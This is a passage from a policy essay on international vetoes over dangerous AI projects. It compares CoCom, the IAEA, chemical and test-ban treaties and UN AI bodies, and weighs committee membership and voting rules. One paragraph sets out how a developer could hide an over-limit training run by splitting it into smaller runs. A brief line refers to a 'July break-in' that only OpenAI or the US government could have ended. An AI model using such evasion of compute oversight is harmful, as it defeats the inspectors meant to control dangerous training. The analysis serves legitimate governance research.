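CoCom's members had more success because the goods they were blocking needed an export licence. The committee began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no founding treaty and kept its proceedings secret, so its refusals are hard to count. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a particularly sensitive item to the Soviet bloc needed an exception, which every other member had to approve.

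The strictest member therefore decided how much could be sold. During the 1970s members granted most requests for exceptions, many of which came from the United States. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US government stopped agreeing to exceptions for Soviet buyers. Its refusal blocked nearly all such sales until 1989, including sales that allies wanted to make.

CoCom is the best precedent for a one-vote veto that works, but its members could have disobeyed, because its decisions had no legal force until a member put them into its own law. In the 1950s its members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain announced in 1957 that it would stop applying the extra restrictions, and most other members soon did the same, despite American objections. America's allies accepted CoCom's vetoes partly because they depended on the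 United States for defence and technology. China has no such reason to obey a veto over its AI projects.

Exporters could also evade CoCom by lying about what they were selling. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold a shipyard in Leningrad large milling machines with computer controls from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms maker. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model that needed no exception, so CoCom's other members never had a chance to object.

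Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied a Soviet shipyard with machines for milling submarine propellers, in breach of the export controls that Western governments coordinated through CoCom. CoCom found out because an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in 1985. Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the case became public only in 1987. A Japanese court later fined Toshiba Machine and gave two of its employees suspended prison sentences, and the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both suppliers. By then the shipyard already had the machines. It is unclear how much they helped make Soviet submarines quieter, since some of the quieter submarines were at sea before the machines arrived.

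An AI developer could try the same trick by describing one large training run as several small ones. Ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would each be below the ceiling in the MIRI agreement, but together they would total nine times that ceiling. An inspector who read only the applications might approve all ten. To detect the deception, somebody would have to check whether each run started from the model the previous run produced.

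### A successor without a veto over sales

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia as a member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a voluntary system in which members agree on lists of goods to control and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. Each government decides for itself whether to license an export. If Germany refuses to sell a machine tool and another member sells the same model to the same buyer, Germany can complain but can't stop the sale.

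Members of Wassenaar still have a veto over changes to the lists, which require consensus. A disagreement about adding a new technology leaves everyone free to sell it, whereas under CoCom a disagreement about an exception stopped the sale. Russia has used its veto to obstruct updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. They can't expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would require Russia's consent.

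Wassenaar is therefore a poor model for stopping dangerous AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites it, alongside the nuclear and chemical regimes, as an inspiration for a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent very large training runs. That proposal, with caps built into chips and limits on production, would be far stricter than anything Wassenaar's members have accepted.

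CoCom's experience with computers is more relevant. CoCom restricted computers by processing speed and had to keep raising the limits as ordinary machines became faster. A limit on AI training would have to fall as algorithms improved. Lowering a limit is politically harder than raising one, because it takes away freedom that developers already have. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less computation. That would give the committee an agreed signal to act on, though members might still argue about which tests to use.

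### What happens after the IAEA finds a violation

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country has violated its safeguards agreement. The agency's Statute requires a simple majority of the members present and voting. If the board finds a violation, it calls on the country to remedy it and reports it to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but only the conference of all member states can suspend the country's privileges as a member, by a two-thirds vote on the board's recommendation. The board can't close a reactor, and as Wasil and colleagues point out, the Security Council decides on sanctions and military action.

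| Board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | The Security Council asked it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31 | 0 | 2 | No UN sanctions until after its first nuclear test, in 2006 |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | No action by the Council |
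| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Israel attacked Iran the next day |

Abstentions make it easier for the IAEA's board to pass these findings. Fewer than half of its 35 members voted for the one against Syria. The Test Ban Treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council, or about 59%, to approve an inspection. With the same threshold, the IAEA's board would need 21 votes, and neither the Syrian finding nor the June 2025 finding against Iran would have passed.

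North Korea's case shows how little a large majority can achieve. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's declaration of plutonium didn't match their samples. The board asked for access to two more sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the country to the Security Council within weeks. North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but under a deal with the United States that promised fuel oil and two power reactors. When the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first referral.

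IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s without discovering a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a complex they were inspecting. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave the IAEA the power to remove or destroy anything Iraq could use to make a nuclear weapon, and by early 1994 inspectors had taken away all the known weapons-usable material. This is the agency's most complete success at stopping a programme, but it followed a military defeat, which no committee could impose on the United States or China.

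Iraq also shows that inspectors can't always stop a government from acting on a false suspicion. In March 2003 the IAEA's director reported that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. An AI inspectorate might find a data centre harmless and still fail to prevent a rival from attacking it.

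The Iranian case began when an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's board took until February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA later confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying for a while after the United States left the deal in 2018, then gradually stopped as American sanctions tightened.

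Iran limited its nuclear programme under a bargain with six powers, which would probably not have lifted sanctions without inspectors to check that Iran was complying. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had failed to account for undeclared nuclear material and activities, but it put off reporting the finding to the UN Security Council. Israel, which had been planning an attack for months, began bombing Iran on 13 June. The board did not refer the finding to the Council until September 2026, almost fifteen months after making it.

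The agency has never stopped a determined government simply by voting. It has probably deterred some countries from starting nuclear weapons programs, because they expected inspectors to catch them. Those cases cannot be counted, because most countries without nuclear weapons have never seriously tried to build any, and many would not have tried even without inspections.

### How the IAEA's inspections grew

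In its early years, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected only particular reactors and materials, usually because the supplier had insisted on it. From the early 1970s, countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors still concentrated on the sites a country had declared, which allowed Iraq to hide much of its nuclear programme.

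The discoveries in Iraq led to a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information and let them visit other locations, sometimes at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take dust samples that may reveal secret enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times during a dispute.

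Belfield expects an AI agency's powers to grow in a similar way. The IAEA's history partly supports this, but the agency gained its new powers only after a failure, and negotiating them took another six years. An AI agency's founding treaty could shorten this delay by including stronger powers that members could later vote to activate, though governments might refuse to sign such a treaty.

### Two opposite votes on inspections

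Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do this only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. The country requesting the inspection and the country to be inspected can't vote.

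Under the Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. If two fifths of the members on each council wanted an inspection, two fifths opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rules, because the 16 opponents would need 31 votes to block it. It would not go ahead under the test-ban rules, because the 20 supporters would need 30 votes to approve it.

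Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the inspectors report on their progress within 25 days, and they can continue unless a majority of the whole council, or 26 members, votes to stop them. An accused country therefore has its best chance to avoid scrutiny when the council votes on whether to begin the inspection, because it needs only 22 members to vote no or abstain.

The chemical weapons rule seems better for AI. An unnecessary visit to a data centre would delay the developer by a few days and perhaps expose some secrets, but a prohibited training run might go undetected if inspectors missed a necessary visit. Rivals could abuse the rule to spy on each other, so inspectors should see only what they need to settle the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accused country cover sensitive equipment for this reason.

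No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. Governments may hold back because a false accusation would embarrass them, while a correct one might force them to reveal how they knew. They may also fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but an unused rule is weak evidence that a great power would let inspectors in.

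An accused country would also have time to prepare, because the convention lets it keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Chemical weapons can leave traces that are difficult to remove in that time, but a developer could delete the records of a training run in minutes, unless the chips or the data centre kept a separate log that the developer couldn't alter.

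Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which don't require an accusation, have achieved much more. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched eight countries destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States finished last, in July 2023. It and Russia had already decided to give up these weapons, so their destruction doesn't show that either country would have obeyed a body that refused it permission. Russia may not have declared everything. Britain blamed it for a 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok.

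Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW removed or destroyed. It kept using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russian vetoes in the Security Council prevented stronger action. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew its president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024.

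### A treaty that 44 countries can block

Nobody has yet voted on a test-ban inspection, because the treaty isn't in force. It opened for signature in 1996 and can't take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. At the end of 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Each of the 44 can therefore in effect veto the whole treaty, as the US Senate did in 1999 when it voted 51 to 48 against ratification.

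Even so, the treaty has had some influence. Its monitoring stations already operate, and they detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. In the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. Governments may have held back because of the treaty, but some also had little need for new tests because they had computer simulations and data from earlier ones.

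An AI treaty that waited for every country with a large data centre could end the same way. One that started without China or the United States would leave out the most important projects. The MIRI agreement needs only those two countries to start, which makes the start easier to negotiate but means either country can prevent it.

The closest precedent for a two-country body is the commission that oversaw New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how the two countries inspected each other and settled disputes in the commission, which decided by consensus. Inspections paused during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could properly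 verify that the other was doing so. A quarrel over Taiwan could end American and Chinese inspections of AI data centres in the same way. A treaty establishing those inspections should therefore say what happens to training runs if inspections stop. Halting the runs would be safest.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Many researchers think that AI is too different from nuclear technology for these precedents to help much. Hatz finds the same objections throughout the literature: AI is software, private firms develop it, it advances quickly, and governments disagree about its dangers. She argues that the history is still useful, partly because people can learn what to avoid from nuclear policies that wouldn't work for AI.

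The strongest objection is that inspectors can't measure intelligence the way they weigh uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. In Iran, it could not verify 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60%, which contained enough uranium-235 for ten such quantities. Inspectors knew how much was missing even when they didn't know where it was. Nobody has defined a comparable quantity for AI. If someone steals a model's weights, the original is still there, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

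Inspectors can count chips. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need up to five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and such a site would be hard to hide. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that if governments focus on hardware, they could reduce the problems of verification to a level they have handled before. Others point out that chips aren't radioactive, so a small hidden cluster would be harder to find than hidden uranium. The comparison with uranium is fairly good before training but poor afterwards, because the finished model may fit on a few disks.

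Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to international control than it looks. CoCom dealt with private exporters, and the OPCW regularly inspects private chemical plants. Government ownership did let two leaders settle the use of the atomic bomb between them, and no government owns OpenAI or Anthropic. But state-owned firms can disobey too. Kongsberg belonged to the Norwegian state when it supplied the Soviet shipyard. Ownership matters less than whether the host government will punish a firm that disobeys, as Japan and the United States eventually punished Toshiba Machine.

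Disagreement about the danger of AI is harder to get around. After Hiroshima, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do. Some governments regard frontier AI as a threat to humanity, but others see it mainly as a source of growth and power and will regard a committee's refusal as sabotage. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up because armies had other ways to kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows chlorine for treating water and forbids it as a weapon, so the chemical industry lost little. A single AI model might design both medicines and poisons, and a committee that destroyed the model to prevent the poisons would lose the medicines too.

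The IAEA's pace would also be far too slow for AI. Its board made its first referral three and a half years after Iran's secret sites were exposed. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer would need about a forty-seventh as much after such a delay. A project that had required a huge data centre might then fit into an ordinary one.

If that happened, biology would be a better comparison than uranium. Dangerous germs, like model weights, are easy to copy and hide, and laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicines and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them. American officials argued that a country that cheated could still hide its work in places it didn't have to declare, and they worried about exposing companies' secrets. The Soviet Union had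 joined the convention and then built a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned the programme's true size only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

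## Who should sit on the committee?

Seats on a veto committee could go to the people a dangerous project would harm, the people who can judge its danger, or the people who can stop it. These are usually different groups. In the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face was harmed, METR and Redwood Research had the skills to investigate, and only OpenAI or the US government could have ended the test.

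Exposure to harm is a good reason for having a vote. If a model could disrupt one region's power grid, that region has a special claim to be heard. But a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everybody, so exposure doesn't help narrow down who should vote on the projects that matter most.

Having technical experts on the committee would help it miss fewer dangers and block fewer safe projects, though experts could do much of this as witnesses or staff, without voting. Someone also has to decide how many blocked safe projects are as bad as one missed danger, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question.

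The host government needs a seat because it would have to carry out most of the committee's refusals. It can sit on the committee without the power to protect its own projects.

### States, experts, citizens or a mixture

| Members | How they would get their seats | Who could block a project | Who would have no direct say |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Election by other states, or a permanent seat | Enough governments to reach the threshold | People whose government ignores them |
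| Experts | Selection for knowledge | Enough specialists who think the project dangerous | Most of the people at risk |
| Citizens | A lottery | Enough ordinary people who have heard the evidence | The governments that must enforce the refusal |
| A mixture | Quotas for each group | Depends on whether the groups vote together or separately | Any group without a quota |

Citizens chosen by lottery would be hard to lobby in advance, and they would have no careers in government or industry to protect. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly drew 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change, but their recommendations were not binding. A lottery weighted by population would give India about 18 of 100 seats, China 17 and the United States four. A nine-seat committee chosen this way would have no American member about two-thirds of the time.

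Small panels would also be erratic. Suppose 55% of the world's people would block a project after hearing the evidence. A 99-member panel deciding by majority vote would then block it 84% of the time, but a nine-member panel only 62%. Either panel's decision would depend heavily on who chose its witnesses.

A committee with mixed membership can easily leave out important groups. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to the technology. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission's members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but no academics or civil society groups. If a commission like this had a veto, companies would be judging the models of their competitors and customers.

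How votes are counted matters as much as how many seats each group gets. Suppose a committee has five government delegates, five experts and five citizens. If approval takes eight of the fifteen votes, the citizens can't block anything on their own. If approval takes a majority of each group, any three citizens can block a proposal.

### Separate chambers in the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, counts some of its votes by group. Its Council has 36 members. Four come from the largest consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed, four from the largest investors in seabed mining and four from the largest exporters of those metals. Six more are developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and the other 18 are chosen to balance the world's regions. For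 the votes counted by group, each group of four forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the remaining 24 members form another.

The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a substantive decision needs two thirds of those voting and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three exporting countries can therefore defeat a rule that the other 33 members want.

The rule is reversed for mining applications. Once the Authority's expert commission has recommended an application, the Council can refuse it only with two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Otherwise the application is approved, normally after 60 days. So two of the four investor countries can protect a project that every other Council member opposes.

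An AI committee could have separate chambers for countries that host frontier developers, countries that make chips, and all other countries. Countries without developers could stop a training run if every chamber had to approve it, whereas the hosts could protect each other's runs if every chamber had to agree to a halt. The founders should therefore copy the International Seabed Authority Council's rule for ordinary decisions, which lets any chamber block a decision, and avoid its rule for mining applications, which requires every chamber to agree to a rejection.

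The chambers were partly an attempt to bring in the United States. Ronald Reagan rejected the original seabed treaty in 1982, objecting that it gave the United States too little influence over decisions, that other countries could later amend the mining rules without its consent, and that mining companies would have to hand over technology. A 1994 agreement created the chambers, removed the duty to transfer technology and reserved a Council seat for the United States if it joined. Bill Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. Ratification needs a two-thirds majority, and in 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, enough to defeat it. Better voting rules were not enough because many opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and submitting to one at all.

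In April 2025 Donald Trump bypassed the Authority by ordering officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law.

### Countries without frontier developers

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs and that 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Most governments would therefore be affected by frontier AI but could not stop a project or, in many cases, test a model.

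Governments have a strong claim to some of the votes, but safety may not be their main reason for wanting a veto. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government that badly needs computing power might approve a risky project in exchange for access to the resulting model, or block a safe one until it got access. The committee's founders could reduce this temptation by promising every member a share of the benefits regardless of how it votes.

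A seat is also of little use to a country that can't afford to participate fully. Zambia abstained in a UN vote on AI in November 2026 because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. An AI committee could pay for technical staff shared by members without their own laboratories.

The UN Security Council shows why permanent seats are a poor way to divide power. Its five permanent members are the victors of the Second World War, and Africa has no permanent seat. Since 2005, the African Union has demanded at least two permanent seats with vetoes. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats too and have offered not to use a veto for at least 15 years. Italy, Pakistan and others would rather add elected seats. In 2024, the United States supported two permanent African seats without vetoes. The Council has grown only once, in 1965,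 when it gained four elected members.

An AI committee that gave permanent seats to today's leading countries could face the same dispute much sooner, because the lead in AI can change within years. The IAEA's method is better. Each year its outgoing board gives seats on the next board to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced member from any region that would otherwise be left out, and the general conference elects the rest. A similar rule for AI could rank countries by computing power or by their largest recent training runs, though governments would argue about the figures.

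### A veto for affected communities

Sahoo and colleagues would give the people most exposed to military AI and surveillance a binding veto. They argue that these people understand how a system causes harm in ways that outside experts miss, and that institutions can ignore what they hear in a consultation. Their example is a research committee with at least two faculty members, one ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. It could refuse a project only on grounds defined beforehand, such as a credible risk of military use, and researchers could appeal.

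The example does not specify a voting rule. If a committee of exactly five decided by simple majority, the other three members could always outvote the two community members. Together, the two would have a veto only if approval required at least four votes or if they voted as a separate chamber.

The closest working model is the institutional review board, which must approve most American medical research on people and whose refusal is binding. Each board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with greatly reducing abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study, which left Black men untreated for decades. But the boards protect a study's subjects and don't consider how others might later use its results, which is the main danger with AI. Sahoo and colleagues also admit that institutions and hostile groups can capture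 bodies with a veto.

A veto for affected communities suits systems with identifiable targets. If an army wants to use a targeting model in a border region, the people who live there are fairly easy to find, even if choosing their representatives is not. With a frontier model, the affected community might be hospital patients, programmers who lose their jobs, or all of humanity. If twenty such groups each had a veto and independently objected to 10% of safe projects by mistake, only 12% of safe projects would be approved. Affected groups could instead have the right to delay a release and demand an investigation, with a wider committee making the final decision.

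### What the UN has set up

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the nearest thing to a global committee of experts. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. AP (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

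Governments were already contesting the membership and agenda of the United Nations' AI panel when it was appointed, though it can only publish reports. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). At the same meeting, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

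The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that governments want such panels to give advice that takes account of politics, but that scientists lose credibility if politics influences their findings. A veto would make it much harder to balance these demands, because every finding of danger would stop some government's project.

The panel's first report warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. A week later, on 6 and 7 July, governments, companies and civil society met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries. Every government had an equal seat, but the Dialogue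 doesn't negotiate, so governments had no decisions to block.

The co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced a summary of it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them mentions stopping a dangerous project. Civil society groups had asked for red lines, including bans on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

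EJIL: Talk! finds that governments disagreed about human rights in their statements and said very little about where to deal with threats to peace and security. Their shared theme was access to AI. The next Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, could take up dangerous projects, but most participating governments came to the first with other priorities.

### Deadlock and repressive governments

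Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". This is a good argument against requiring unanimity. The General Assembly could appoint its panel over American objections because it needed only a majority. If committee members judge independently and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe projects, as assumed earlier, a one-vote veto lets 39% of safe projects through on a committee of nine, but only 1.5% on a committee of 40. If a third of the 40 members have to object, they almost never block a safe project.

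The United States objects to broad membership for a different reason. Its delegate Lauren Lovelace told the Assembly that the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, because those governments want "controlled surveillance societies".

A vote in November 2026 gives this worry some support. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. The United States, Britain and the European Union opposed it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. A group led by authoritarian governments can therefore win a simple majority on AI.

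But the draft said states must protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Democracies such as Brazil and India voted for it, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. The draft won only 58% of the vote, excluding abstentions, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

The danger of including a repressive government depends on the committee's powers. If the committee can only refuse projects, such a member can't use it to authorise surveillance abroad, but it might try to block a model that helps people evade censorship, or to steal secrets through inspections. It could do more damage if the committee also wrote standards or distributed models. But excluding all authoritarian governments would leave China free to continue its own projects.

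### What the public would accept

Supporters of broad membership expect people to accept a refusal more readily if their country had a voice in it. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera tested a related idea in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022). They showed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States imaginary versions of the UN with randomly varied rules. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority and giving control to bodies that represented citizens more directly. Their preferences also depended on whether their country would gain or lose influence.

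It is easier to choose between imaginary institutions than to obey a real one, so a more useful experiment would tell two random groups that an international committee had blocked a valuable AI model developed in their own country, and vary only the voting rule. If about half would accept the decision under one rule, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in acceptance.

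Polls show that people want AI controlled but don't settle who should control it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. That year the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. An executive council of the United States and China, as in the MIRI agreement, would therefore start with little public trust in much of the world. Neither poll included a question on whether people would accept a foreign veto over their own country's AI.

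### Who gets the job once it carries a veto

A government that tolerates a cautious, critical adviser might replace her with somebody more compliant if she gained a veto over its projects. A fair assessment of the veto would therefore compare the cautious adviser without it to the successor who might hold it.

Under the three-vote rule, the nine-member committee in the earlier example misses 0.4% of dangerous projects. If governments replaced its members with people who each objected to only 30% of dangerous projects, it would miss 46%. An advisory panel of the original members would then prevent more disasters than the committee if governments followed more than 54% of the panel's warnings. If the new members each objected to half of all dangerous projects, the committee would miss only 9%, and the panel would do better only if governments followed more than 91% of its warnings. The veto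 is therefore worth having unless it results in much more timid members or governments already listen to advice.

International officials have lost their jobs after annoying powerful member states. José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, tried to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention while the United States was considering war. The US government accused him of mismanagement, and in April 2002 members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. Also in April 2002, Robert Watson lost his post as chair of the UN's climate science panel, which advises governments but has no veto, after the United States backed another candidate.

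Long, non-renewable terms would help, since nobody could threaten to deny members reappointment. The committee could also draw the members for each case by lot from a larger group that many countries had approved. The World Trade Organization's appeals body used random rotation to choose three of its seven judges for each dispute. This made it hard to pick a friendly judge for a particular case, but it didn't stop the United States from blocking new appointments.

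### Breadth against speed

A wide membership can elect a small council, as the IAEA's does, so broad representation doesn't require all 193 countries to discuss every training run. But a council that has to satisfy many governments will probably be slower than one with two or three members. The UN's scientific panel produced its first report about ten months after it was created, and a frontier training run can finish in a third of that time.

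A committee's slowness matters less for safety if projects need its permission to start. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and is equally likely to become dangerous on any of them. A small committee orders a halt after three days, and host governments obey it 60% of the time. A broad committee takes 30 days, but governments obey it 80% of the time because more of them helped to choose its members. If both recognise every danger and the run continues while they deliberate, the small committee prevents 58% of disasters and the broad one 56%. If the run has to wait for permission, the small committee prevents 60% and the broad one 80%. The broad committee is then safer, though developers wait 27 days longer for each decision.

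Nobody knows how long committees would really take to decide or how often their decisions would be obeyed. Governments could measure the delays by giving committees of different sizes and compositions test cases with planted faults. If broad committees decided almost as quickly and found as many faults, the case for a small one would be much weaker. Obedience is harder to test, because an official in an exercise has no valuable project to lose. Past cases could mislead too, since broad bodies may win obedience by avoiding orders that powerful countries would reject. The best evidence would come from real but minor refusals, such as short pauses after security incidents. Governments would need to give broad and narrow committees similar cases and record which decisions the hosts carried out.

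## Would a few firms and their governments obey?

Whoever sits on the committee, most of its refusals would go to a few firms in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build the leading American models, and their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Computing power is just as concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that computing power, up from a 40% share in 2019. Epoch's data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners may be more secretive, so the true shares could be quite different.

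American firms also build abroad. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which makes the United Arab Emirates a host government too. The Emirati government could cut off the electricity, but OpenAI could then move the work to an American site.

### Why having few developers could help or hurt

If only eight firms matter, inspectors have few sites to watch and negotiators have few parties to bind. If each developer has an independent 5% chance per year of secretly breaking the rules, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 34% with eight developers and 92% with fifty.

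But the same concentration leaves two governments to decide whether to obey the committee. Their firms lead, so they would give up the most by obeying, and either could refuse on behalf of every developer in its territory. The committee would also need those firms' help to judge their models, since outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Fifty developers in thirty countries would be harder to inspect, but no single government could then defy the committee on behalf of most of the industry.

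Recent refusals suggest that firms obey their own governments within days. There are far fewer cases of a leading developer obeying anybody else.

### Refusals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's directors made the best-known attempt to overrule an AI company's management. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They were the board of a non-profit that controlled the company, so no investor could legally outvote them. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

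The directors weren't blocking a model, and a law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that product safety concerns hadn't caused it. The episode still matters for a veto committee, because a legal right to say no does little if the people it binds can continue their work elsewhere. A refusal by the US government would be harder to escape, since it would bind Microsoft too. An international committee would have the same advantage only if every country with a capable developer enforced its decisions.

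In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management and gave it explicit authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if it fell within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's members sit on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring. They don't answer to Altman, but the foundation would lose money along with the other shareholders if they blocked a profitable model.

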